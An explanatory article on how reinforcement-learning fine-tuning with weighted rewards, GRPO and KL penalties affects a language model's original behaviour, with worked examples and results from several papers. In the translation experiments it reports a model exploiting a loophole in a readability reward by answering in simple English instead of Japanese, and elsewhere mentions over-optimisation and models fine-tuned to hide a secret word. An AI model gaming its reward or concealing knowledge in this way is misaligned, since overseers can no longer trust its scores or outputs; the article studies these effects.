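# Whether reinforcement-learning fine-tuning with several rewards preserves a model's original behaviour

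## Weighted rewards and what it means to preserve behaviour

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is a late stage in the training of a language model. A developer takes a model that already works, collects answers from it, scores them, and adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The score often combines several goals, such as correctness, brevity, a fixed format and safety, but it does not measure most of what the model can do. Developers would usually like training to leave the rest unchanged, including the model's French, its knowledge of tax law and its manner with an upset customer. The procedure does not guarantee this, and "unchanged" can mean several different things.

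### One training step

For example, a developer might want a school mathematics assistant to give correct, short and well-formatted answers. Given a problem, the model assigns a probability to every answer it could write, then samples its answer from that distribution. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation is called a *policy*, so the model is a policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook (Lambert, 2025), treats the prompt as the situation and the whole answer as a single action. The policy just before reinforcement learning begins is called the *original model*, or the *reference model* when training penalises departures from it.

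A *reward* is a number that scores an answer. It may come from a rule, such as a check of the final figure against an answer key, or from a second model that predicts human preferences. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained an assistant much like this one. They used one reward for accuracy, one for conciseness and one for clear step-by-step working (the nearest thing there to a format reward), each worth 0 or 1. Training needs a single number, so their baseline runs multiplied each reward by a fixed weight and added the results. That total is the *weighted reward*:

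R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

In one of their settings accuracy had a weight of 0.5 and the other two had 0.25 each.

Such mixtures are common. Lambert lists DeepSeek R1 and Magistral among the reasoning models trained with an extra reward for format, and INTELLECT-2 as one trained with a small length penalty throughout. *SmartThinker* (2026) says that most work using reinforcement learning to shorten a model's reasoning relies on a fixed formula combining accuracy and length. The recipe in *Aryabhata 2* (2026) multiplies the accuracy and format rewards instead of adding them, so a wrong answer earns nothing even if it is well formatted, whereas under the weights above, a wrong answer that is short and well formatted still earns half the points.

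The most common way to turn scores into training, at least in the studies that matter here, is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes several answers to the same problem. Each answer then receives an *advantage*, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

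Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely. The developer then repeats the step on more batches of problems, often thousands of times.

Suppose the maths assistant writes four answers to one problem. The table shows what happens to them under the weights above and under the nearly equal weights that Lu and colleagues also tried.

| Answer | Reward, accuracy at 0.5 | Advantage | Reward, equal weights | Advantage |
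|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short, well formatted | 1.00 | +1.22 | 1.00 | +1.16 |
| Correct, long, badly formatted | 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.39 |
| Wrong, short, well formatted | 0.50 | 0 | 0.67 | +0.39 |
| Wrong, long, badly formatted | 0 | −1.22 | 0 | −1.16 |

With half the weight on accuracy, the correct but rambling answer scores exactly the group's mean, so training doesn't push its probability up or down. With equal weights, training makes that answer less likely and the wrong but tidy one more likely. This is a single invented group, and such effects may cancel out over many problems. But it shows that weights that look like a matter of taste can determine whether training discourages a correct answer.

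The figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by three here instead of four; *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention, the size of the group and the variety of its rewards. If all four answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Some recipes, including *Aryabhata 2*, subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, part of a widely used open-source library, adds up the weighted rewards before computing the advantage, so the advantage does not show which objective earned the points.

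### Measuring and limiting the drift

The usual yardstick for how far a policy has moved is the *KL divergence*. For a given prompt, write π(y) for the probability that the trained model gives answer y and π₀(y) for the probability under the original model. Then

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

where the sum runs over all possible answers. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the result is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Say the original maths assistant gave a long answer 80% of the time and a short one 20% of the time, and training reversed the proportions. Treating these as the only two possible answers, the divergence is 0.83 nats.

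The measure penalises new behaviour more heavily than the loss of old behaviour. If the original model split its answers evenly between two methods of solution and the trained model uses only one, the divergence is 0.69 nats. If the trained model instead gives half its probability to an answer that the original produced one time in a thousand, the divergence is about 2.8 nats. There are too many possible answers to sum over, so in practice software samples answers from the trained model and compares the probabilities that the two models assign to them.

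A *KL penalty* builds this measure into training. The developer subtracts β times the divergence from the reward, where β is a coefficient chosen in advance, so that the model maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The larger β is, the closer the model stays to its starting point and the less it changes to increase reward. The objective has an exact solution, which scales the original model's probabilities up or down according to reward.

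Many recent recipes leave the penalty out. Hugging Face's trainer sets β to zero by default, and Hugging Face describes leaving the term out as common practice. Lambert says developers of reasoning models dropped it because training runs grew longer and the rewards became less prone to over-optimisation, in which a model gets worse in ways that raise its score. *Aryabhata 2* left it out because two copies of the model did not fit in the memory of the team's two processors. Other recipes keep the penalty, including *iGRPO* (2026), a recipe for mathematical reasoning. Lambert also describes the KL penalty as the most popular control in training on human preferences as of 2026. An example configuration in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, with one reward for accuracy and one for format, sets β to 0.001.

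When developers remove the KL penalty, they usually still use *clipping*, which limits how strongly one update can respond to a change in an answer's probability. Clipping compares the model with the version that wrote the latest batch of answers, not with the original model, so many small updates can add up to a large change from the original. Even when developers keep the penalty, it may work imperfectly. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that a popular shortcut for estimating the divergence, when used in training, pushes the model in a somewhat different direction from the true KL penalty.

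### Activations, features and the tools that read them

Besides the visible drift in a model's answers, a second kind of change happens inside the model. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a vector (a long list of numbers) called an *activation* for every token (a word or piece of a word). Later layers work from these activations, and the model uses the last of them to produce its next word.

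A *feature* is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a recognisable concept or pattern. For example, when the text switches to French, the activations might shift along one direction, and the size of the shift would indicate how strongly the model represents French. Individual activations seldom have such a clear meaning, so researchers look for directions that combine many of them.

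The standard tool for finding features is the *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE. It is a small network that receives an activation a and rewrites it as a sum

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … 

where b is a constant vector, each d is a feature's direction and each f is that feature's strength. Training forces most of the strengths to be zero, so that any one activation breaks down into a handful of active features. People, or another language model, then label each feature by reading passages in which it is strong. An SAE learns its directions from the activations of one particular model, and nothing obliges a later version of that model to keep using them.

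A *feature decoder* is any tool that turns activations into readable form, and some of the newer ones are language models. Anthropic calls its version an activation oracle. Researchers take activations from a target model, add them to the early internal state of a second model at a row of placeholder tokens, and ask the second model a question in plain English. They train it on questions with known answers, such as whether a passage expresses a positive sentiment or which words came just before a given token. A related design, the natural language autoencoder, adds another model that tries to rebuild the activation from the description. An SAE takes much less compute to run and can in principle reveal things nobody thought to ask about, but it is limited to a fixed list of concepts. An oracle can answer in sentences, though its answers can be made up.

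### Four meanings of "preserved"

A developer who claims that training preserved a model could mean that its distribution of outputs stayed the same, that it kept its abilities on tasks outside the training, that its internal features remained, or that the tools for reading those features still work. Training can preserve some of these without preserving the others.

A model's outputs can change while its abilities stay the same. The maths assistant that switched from mostly long to mostly short answers moved 0.83 nats and may solve the same problems as before. Conversely, *forgetting*, a loss of ability on tasks that the fine-tuning did not train, can occur even when the average divergence is small. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is in Welsh, and training shifts the model's Welsh answers by 5 nats and ruins them. If nothing else moves, the average over all prompts is 0.005 nats. A developer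 who measures divergence only on maths problems would not detect this loss.

Some of the evidence on abilities is encouraging. Lambert reports that Tülu 3, an open model he helped to build, kept its capabilities across a broad set of tests after reinforcement learning on maths prompts alone. But that reward was narrow, so the result does not show what happens when correctness competes with brevity and format. The training curves in *Olmo 3* (2025) show another open model, trained on a mixture of rewards for maths, code, instruction-following and general quality, gradually diverging from its reference model as the overall reward rose. This divergence is a change in the distribution of outputs, and does not by itself mean that the model forgot anything.

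A model's internal features can change even when all its answers stay the same. For example, if we shuffle the order of the numbers in a model's activations, and shuffle the weights that produce and read those numbers to match, the model's outputs will be exactly the same. But its features will lie along different directions, so an SAE fitted to the original model will return nonsense. This change is more drastic than anything ordinary fine-tuning does, so the example shows only that features can change without affecting behaviour.

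A tool can also fail even though the features remain. For example, if training left the direction for French unchanged but halved the signal's typical strength, later layers could adapt and keep using the signal, while an SAE that discards weak signals would no longer detect French.

The tool can also keep working when behaviour changes. Anthropic trained its oracles only on the original model, then tested them on models fine-tuned to have a new habit, such as hinting at a secret word without ever stating it. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four tasks that required uncovering hidden knowledge or misbehaviour. These changes in behaviour were narrow, so the result does not show how well a decoder would work after a long training run on a weighted reward.

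The literature sometimes uses similar words for two standards of accuracy. *Behavioural fidelity* is how closely the fine-tuned model's outputs and abilities match the original's outside the intended change. *Explanation faithfulness* is whether an explanation accurately describes what the explained model represents or does. In an example from Anthropic, a model may have picked up several clues about a user without combining them into the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle given the same activations might draw that conclusion itself. Its report would then be correct about the user but misdescribe what the model had concluded. Testing the model's own answers would not reveal this error, because the model's behaviour never changed.

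### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical analysis can identify exactly which policy a given reward and penalty favour, but real training may not find that policy. Controlled training runs can isolate the effect of the reward weights, but researchers mostly run them on small models and report mainly the objectives they trained for. Lu and colleagues, for instance, mainly report accuracy, length and clarity. Before-and-after tests measure forgetting directly, but only on the tasks researchers thought to include, and most of these tests involve training with a single reward. Measurements of a model's weights and features can detect changes that have not yet appeared in its answers, but it is harder to tell whether those changes matter to users. Developers' reports cover the models that people actually use, but reinforcement learning is only one of several stages in training those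 models, so a change in the finished model is hard to attribute to any one stage.

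## Theory: what a weighted reward with a KL penalty does to the original model

Write J for the penalised objective, with R as the weighted reward:

J(π) = average of R under π − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

For any given prompt, exactly one policy maximises J. A short formula for that policy shows how much of the original model would remain if training reached it. Real training runs often stop before reaching that policy.

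### The best policy

Take the original probability of each answer, multiply it by exp(R/β), and rescale the results so that they add up to one:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of all the products before rescaling. To see why no other policy does better, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

R(y) = β · log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β · log Z

Put this into J. The terms containing π₀ cancel, which leaves

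J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only maximiser. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives the proof in this form. The proof shows that training with a KL penalty amounts to moving the model towards a fixed target, which the developer sets by choosing the rewards, the weights and β.

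Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, the standard method for updating beliefs on evidence. The original model is the belief before the evidence, exp(R/β) measures how strongly the evidence supports each answer, and π* is the updated belief. They point out that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer or answers, even if the reward perfectly measures what people want.

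When R is a weighted sum, the exponential splits into one factor for each objective:

exp(R/β) = exp(w₁r₁/β) · exp(w₂r₂/β) · …

The mathematics also applies beyond language models. *DeRaDiff* (2026), a paper on image generators, uses the same optimum for a weighted sum of rewards.

### Three answers to one problem

Suppose the original maths assistant gives one of three answers to a problem. Answer A is short and wrong, B is long and correct, and C is short and correct. One reward is 1 for a correct answer, and another is 1 for a short answer. Each reward has a weight of 0.5, and β is also 0.5.

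A and B each earn a weighted reward of 0.5, and C earns 1. The formula therefore multiplies A's and B's probabilities by e (about 2.7) and C's by e² (about 7.4), then rescales. The table also shows the result if the developer scores shortness 0 or 5 instead of 0 or 1 and changes nothing else.

| | Original | Optimum, shortness scored 0 or 1 | Optimum, shortness scored 0 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: short, wrong | 0.500 | 0.427 | 0.642 |
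| B: long, correct | 0.400 | 0.341 | 0.009 |
| C: short, correct | 0.100 | 0.232 | 0.349 |
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Share of short answers | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| KL from original (nats) | 0 | 0.07 | 0.56 |

When shortness is scored 0 or 1, both objectives improve and the model barely changes. If the score is 0 or 5 instead, accuracy drops by 14 percentage points and the original model's most common correct answer almost disappears, even though the weight on correctness is still 0.5 and the KL penalty still applies.

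### What the formula keeps and what it changes

If two answers earn the same total reward, the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. With shortness scored 0 or 1, A and B remain at 5 to 4, although each loses about 15% of its probability to C. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the optimum as preserving the original policy while tilting it exponentially by the reward. If every answer to a prompt scores the same, their probabilities don't change. This is the best theoretical argument that reinforcement learning preserves unrewarded behaviour.

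The argument gets weaker as the developer adds objectives, because each one is another way for answers to differ in reward. With a reward only for correctness, B and C score the same. As β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the original with its wrong answers removed and the relative probabilities of the correct ones unchanged. In this example, the filtered model gives B 80% of the time and C 20%, at a KL of 0.69 nats. Adding a reward for shortness makes C score higher than B. As β shrinks towards zero, the probability of C then approaches 100%, at a KL of 2.30 nats, and the probability of B approaches zero even though B was the original model's more likely correct answer.

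Keeping the original odds between correct answers does not guarantee variety, either. If the original model gives one correct solution 99 times as often as another, the optimum keeps that ratio, and removing the wrong answers gives the more common solution an even larger share of the output. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that with a weak penalty and equal rewards for correct answers, the optimum itself tends to concentrate on few answers.

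An answer with an original probability of zero stays at zero, because the optimum only rescales the original probabilities. Real language models give almost every string some tiny probability, so it is more useful to know that no answer's probability can grow by more than a factor of exp(range of R / β). In the example with shortness scored 0 or 1, R runs from 0 to 1 at most, so the limit is about 7.4, and the optimum could not turn a one-in-a-million answer into a common one. With β at 0.001, as in Hugging Face's example configuration, the limit would be e¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too large to matter in practice. Trained models show some sign of this conservatism. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports that training on automatically checked rewards kept 93–99% of the questions the base model could solve and added few new ones, though this finding is not about competing objectives.

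The weights and β affect the formula only through the ratio R/β, so doubling every weight has the same effect as halving β. A developer who raises all the weights to make the rewards count more therefore also weakens the effect of the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to the original.

An objective's influence depends on its weight multiplied by how much its reward varies among the model's answers. Suppose correctness is scored 0 or 1 and shortness 0 or 5, each with a weight of 0.5. The shortness reward then has the same effect as one scored 0 or 1 with a weight of 2.5. With a KL coefficient of 0.5, training would multiply the probability of a short answer relative to a long one by e⁵ (about 148), but that of a correct answer relative to a wrong one by only 2.7. If every answer to a prompt is already short, the shortness reward adds the same constant to all of them and has no effect,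 whatever its weight. So the balance between objectives can differ from prompt to prompt and shift as the model changes.

### How GRPO departs from the formula

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so doubling all the weights has no effect, but halving β still weakens the KL penalty. The relative scale of the objectives also matters, so scoring shortness as 0 or 5 would still let it outweigh correctness.

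Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derive the policies GRPO would settle on if clipping had no effect. For large groups, they find that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards acts like multiplying the penalty weight β by that standard deviation, so the effective penalty shrinks as the model's answers become more alike in reward. They also show that GRPO's usual penalty term acts like the KL divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π₀ ‖ π), once training has settled. This changes the rule for reweighting answers, but answers with zero probability under the original model still have zero probability.

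GRPO's result can differ greatly from the closed form. Suppose the original model gives two answers equally often, their weighted rewards differ by only 0.01, and β is 0.04, the default in Hugging Face's library when Vojnovic and Yun wrote their paper. The closed form moves the split from 50–50 to about 56–44. Their formula for GRPO with large groups gives the slightly better answer more than 99.9% of the probability, because it depends on which answer scores higher but not on by how much.

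This means that giving a reward a small weight may do little to limit its effect. When all the sampled answers are correct, they get the same correctness reward, so a brevity reward with a weight of 0.01 supplies the whole signal, which is as strong as if the weight were 1. Vojnovic and Yun show that subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as *Aryabhata 2* does, restores the reward term to its ordinary form.

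### Which objectives improve: the covariance rule

The closed form describes where training would end. A related calculation gives the direction of a single step. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, treat each update as a small penalised problem of its own, with the current model in place of the original. The updated policy is then π(y) · exp(ηR(y)), rescaled, where the step size η plays the part of 1/β. For small η, the exponential is close to 1 + ηR(y), and rescaling divides by about 1 + η · (mean of R). So

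new π(y) ≈ π(y) · [1 + η · (R(y) − mean of R)]

Now take any one objective with reward r, multiply both sides by r(y) and add up over all the answers:

change in average r ≈ η · Cov(r, R)

The covariance between an objective's reward r and the weighted total R, Cov(r, R), is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when answers that score well on r also tend to score well on R. To first order, an objective improves only if this covariance is positive.

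In the three-answer example, with shortness scored 0 or 1, the original model's average correctness is 0.5, its average weighted reward is 0.55 and the average of their product is 0.3. The covariance is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.025, so accuracy should rise. With shortness scored 0 or 5, the average weighted reward is 1.75 and the average product is 0.5, so the covariance is 0.5 − 0.5 × 1.75 = −0.375, and accuracy should fall. Both signs match the table.

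For a weighted sum, the covariance splits into a contribution from each objective:

Cov(r₁, R) = w₁ · Var(r₁) + w₂ · Cov(r₁, r₂) + …

Var(r₁), the variance of r₁, is the only term that always helps the objective. In the example it contributes 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 to accuracy. The covariance between correctness and shortness is −0.2, because the original model's short answers are mostly wrong. With shortness scored 0 or 1, this subtracts 0.1, leaving a small net gain of 0.025. Accuracy would start to fall if the reward for a short answer rose above 1.25. The net gain depends on the original model's behaviour as much as on the weights, so the same reward could raise accuracy in one model and lower it in another.

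The rule applies only to small steps. If the reward for a short answer is 1.4, the covariance is −0.015, so the first updates lower accuracy. But the full optimum at β = 0.5 has an accuracy of 0.52, above the original 0.50, because the covariance turns positive as C becomes more common. Lu and Jiang extend the rule to clipped updates, provided clipping removes little enough of the signal. They also report training runs in which accuracy fell without a negative covariance beforehand.

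In the derivation, r can stand for any trait of an answer, not only a rewarded objective, so the rule also helps in thinking about preservation. Suppose that only B, the long correct answer, includes an encouraging word for the pupil. No reward measures encouragement, but it covaries negatively with the weighted total (−0.02 with shortness scored 0 or 1), and at the optimum it falls from 40% of answers to 34%. With shortness scored 0 or 5, it falls to under 1%. A trait that has no covariance with the total stays at its original level, at least to first order. Developers could therefore look for untrained behaviours at risk by sampling answers from the original model and checking which traits tend to occur with low scores.

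### What fixed weights can reach

A developer who dislikes the resulting balance can try other weights, but whether any weights give the desired balance depends on which outcomes are possible. A chart can show each policy as a point, with its average accuracy on one axis and average shortness on the other. The Pareto front consists of the points where neither objective can improve without the other getting worse.

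If the developer can use any mixture of policies, for example by following one 30% of the time and another 70%, the mixture's point lies on the straight line between the two policies' points. The reachable set is therefore convex (it has no dents). *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) shows that for standard decision problems with finitely many states and actions, the set is a polygon or its higher-dimensional equivalent, with the Pareto front on its boundary. The corners correspond to policies that always make the same choice in the same situation. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that with K objectives, the best policy under any sensible way of combining the objectives needs to mix at most K of these policies.

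One objective can fall during training even when the objectives don't conflict. In the three-answer example, always giving answer C achieves full marks on both accuracy and brevity, so the Pareto front is a single point. Accuracy still falls to 0.36 because the original model rarely gives C, the KL penalty discourages moving much probability to it, and the inflated shortness reward makes A the answer that gains reward for the smallest penalty. With shortness still scored 0 or 5, cutting β to 0.1 would raise accuracy to 0.97, but the KL divergence from the original model would be 2.1 nats.

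Harder problems may involve a trade-off between accuracy and brevity. Suppose a thorough answer is right 90% of the time and never counts as short, a medium answer is right 40% of the time and counts as short half the time, and a terse answer is right 10% of the time and always counts as short. With no KL penalty and weights that add up to one, the thorough answer has the highest expected reward when the weight on accuracy is above about 0.56, and the terse answer does when it is below that. No weights select the medium answer. A model that chose between thorough and terse at random, with equal probability, would be right more often than the medium answer (50% of the time) and short equally often. But no weights select that mixture specifically, because at the threshold all mixtures of thorough and terse have the same expected reward.

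If the model cannot mix answers, the reachable set is not convex, and no fixed weights in a weighted sum can select the medium answer even though it is on the Pareto front. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) notes that weighted sums are not always adequate to express what a user wants. One alternative, Tchebycheff scalarization, measures how far each objective falls short of its best achievable value and minimises the largest weighted shortfall. With equal weights, it selects the medium answer, whose largest shortfall is 0.5, compared with 0.8 for the terse answer and 1 for the thorough one. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) recommends this method because it can cover the whole front.

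A language model samples its answers at random, so it can mix different answers to a single prompt. But the same parameters have to serve every prompt, and averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their behaviour. A developer could keep two models and choose between them at random, but training a single network on a weighted reward is not guaranteed to produce an equivalent mixture. A KL penalty reduces this problem because the optimum then gives some probability to every answer the original model could give, and those probabilities change smoothly with the reward weights. However, the outcome then depends on the original model as well as the weights.

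### Where training ends up instead

When β is zero, the closed form no longer identifies a target, and the objective does not depend on the original model. Dymetman notes that, with a single reward for correctness, a policy that always repeats one correct answer scores as well as one that keeps the original variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse onto a few answers to maximising average reward itself, and a KL penalty opposes that pressure without removing its cause.

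Stopping early can replace the KL penalty. In the idealised updates behind the covariance rule, n steps multiply each original probability by exp(nηR), the same factor the closed form gives for β = 1/(nη). With η = 0.1 and shortness scored 0 or 1, twenty updates would take the three-answer example to the optimum for β = 0.5, and two hundred would give C more than 99.9% of the probability. Two runs with identical rewards and β = 0 can therefore preserve very different amounts of the original model because one ran for longer. This equivalence fits an observation in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that explicit KL penalties often changed little compared with stopping once the divergence reached a chosen level.

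Even with a penalty and unlimited training time, a network may be unable to represent the optimum, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. Dymetman argues that in this case, with a single correctness reward, a very small β does harm. In his toy example, the original model spreads its probability over three correct answers and two wrong ones. One candidate policy is correct 93% of the time and nearly keeps the original mix of correct answers. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives 88% of its probability to one answer. His numbers imply that the penalised objective is higher for the concentrated policy once β falls below about 0.064. If the network can represent these two policies but not the ideal one, lowering β past that point leads to a collapse onto one answer.

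The closed form treats every prompt separately, which is its most serious gap for questions of preservation. It predicts no change on a prompt where all answers score the same, and neither the reward nor the penalty applies to prompts outside the training set. In a real network, the same parameters produce the answers to all prompts, so an update that shortens algebra solutions may also shorten condolence letters. The theory cannot predict by how much. Estimating that requires measurements of how KL relates to forgetting.

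### How much a small divergence guarantees

A small KL divergence limits how much the model's behaviour can change. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, the frequency of any behaviour on a prompt can change by at most the square root of half the divergence. In the example with shortness scored 0 or 1, the KL divergence is 0.07, so no frequency can change by more than 19 percentage points. The largest actual change is 13 points.

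An average over many prompts guarantees much less, because it can hide a large change in a rare category, like the damage to Welsh answers described earlier. This makes it the wrong measure for a developer who cares about rare but serious requests, such as questions about drug doses.

New behaviour can also incur only a small KL penalty if it is occasional. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) calculate in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that raising an answer's probability from q to a much larger α produces a divergence of only about α · log(α/q). Raising it from one in a million to one in a hundred produces a divergence of less than 0.1 nats, not much more than the harmless shift in the three-answer example.

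Kwa and colleagues prove that the KL penalty can fail altogether when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely high scores are not very rare. Some policies then reach an arbitrarily high average reward with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero, without being any more useful than the original model. This cannot happen if the reward has an upper limit, as 0-or-1 scores for correctness, format and length do. It might happen with learned reward models, though the two that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. Their analysis concerns a single reward, but adding bounded rewards to a heavy-tailed one does not remove the tail, so one heavy-tailed component would be enough to cause the problem in a weighted sum.

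The KL divergence used in the penalty, KL(π ‖ π₀), also detects lost behaviour poorly. With shortness scored 0 or 5, answer B falls from 40% to under 1%, but this divergence is 0.56 nats. The reverse divergence is 1.25 nats. It is written KL(π₀ ‖ π) and weights each answer by how often the original model gave it. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both during training and found that raising β sharply reduced the penalised divergence but reduced the reverse one much more slowly. Some of the original model's ways of reasoning had disappeared even though the penalised divergence was small.

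## Training experiments: when one objective dominates

The covariance rule shows how one objective can get worse while the weighted reward goes up, and this does happen in controlled training runs, even with a KL penalty. *Dominance* means that one objective supplies most of the training signal, so the others stall or get worse. Three research teams have studied it by training small language models on several rewards at once and scoring each objective separately. Their results show how rewards compete, but provide much less evidence about whether the models kept the rest of their original behaviour.

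One objective can dominate for three reasons. Its reward may vary more than the others, perhaps only because it uses a larger scale. Its reward may be easier to earn, so the model learns to earn it first and makes less progress on the others. Or the objectives themselves may conflict, so that improving one worsens another. Each cause needs a different remedy, and all three can occur in one training run.

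### Rewards that vary more

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, calculated how strongly each reward drives GRPO when a developer simply adds the rewards together. For large groups of answers and rewards that are uncorrelated with each other, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is

Corr(rᵢ, A) = σᵢ / σ

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of that reward among the answers and σ is the standard deviation of the total. Suppose one reward has a standard deviation of 1 and another has 5. The total then has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The advantage is almost a copy of the second reward, although both have the same weight.

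Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't change which reward dominates within a group, because the division scales all of the group's advantages by the same number. Ichihara and colleagues derive the same ratio for both versions.

Their correction, MO-GRPO, normalises each reward separately and then adds the results:

A = Σ (rᵢ − mean of rᵢ) / (standard deviation of rᵢ)

With K uncorrelated rewards, each now has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, or 0.71 for two rewards. The table shows the results of both methods for three answers whose rewards come from an example in the paper. The advantages use the sample standard deviation, as in the earlier examples.

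| Answer | First reward | Second reward | Advantage, GRPO | Advantage, MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −1.03 | −0.24 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.13 | +0.06 | +0.38 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.05 | +0.97 | −0.13 |

GRPO most strongly reinforces answer 3, which is the worst on the second reward. MO-GRPO reinforces answer 2, which is middling on the first reward and nearly the best on the second.

The correction also makes each reward's scale irrelevant. Scoring shortness as 0 or 5 instead of 0 or 1, which reduced accuracy in the three-answer example, would not change the advantages. However, dividing by the spread can amplify noise. If eight answers are about equally good and a learned reward model scores them slightly differently, MO-GRPO inflates those differences to the same size as a real difference in correctness.

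Ichihara and colleagues tested the method on translation from English, using open models with about 3 billion parameters. They added two rewards with equal weight. One was BLEURT, a learned measure of how well a translation matches a reference, and the other was a readability score. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, then compared each trained model's translations with the original model's. The results for Japanese were:

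| Model | Training | BLEURT | Readability | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |

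GRPO raised readability and lowered BLEURT in all three models. A third of the way through training, Llama was answering a request for easy Japanese with a sentence in simple English. The sentence scored 0.99 for readability because the formula penalises difficult Japanese words and the sentence contained none. The damage was smaller in the other two models, and the judge still preferred Sarashina's GRPO translations to the original model's about two-thirds of the time.

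The same thing happened in Chinese. The original Llama failed to write Chinese in 14.7% of its translations, compared with 68.7% after GRPO and 5.6% after MO-GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues then added a large penalty to the reward for text that wasn't Chinese. This cut GRPO's failures to 1.2% and raised its win rate from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0% with the same penalty. So most of the harm came from a loophole in the readability score, and the difference in variance made the model more likely to exploit it.

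The team also ran two experiments without language models. In a task with 50 possible actions and three rewards, whose noise had standard deviations of roughly 10, 1 and 0.1, GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all. In a simulation of a robot arm with four targets, MO-GRPO averaged a reward of 1.48 per step and GRPO averaged 1.29, out of a possible 1.76 or so. With only five runs each and standard deviations of about 0.25, the second result is weak evidence.

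### Lost differences between groups

Dividing by the standard deviation of the total reward can also make GRPO reinforce an answer that meets two goals no more strongly than an answer that meets one. Suppose the model writes two answers to a problem, and each answer can earn two rewards worth 0 or 1 each. If the first answer earns nothing and the second earns one reward, the totals are 0 and 1. If the second earns both rewards instead, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO assigns advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases.

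*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, proposes normalising each reward before adding them together. When the answers differ on one reward, that reward contributes −0.71 and +0.71 and the other contributes nothing. When they differ on both, the contributions add up to −1.41 and +1.41. MO-GRPO makes the same correction. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of problems, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Without this step, some of the team's runs failed to converge.

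GRPO still ranks the answers within a group by their total reward, but it loses the distinction between groups. Liu and colleagues count the different advantage values each method can produce, and GDPO produces more as the number of answers or rewards grows. But a larger count doesn't necessarily mean a better training signal. Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO can recover a signal when every answer has the same total. Their example is three answers that score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. By their formula, the two normalised rewards cancel, so every advantage is still zero.

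The case for GDPO therefore depends on the training results. In the tool-calling runs, the team trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models to call software tools, such as a search function, in a fixed format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, the format reward was 0 or 1, and both had a weight of 1. The scores below average five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use.

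| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

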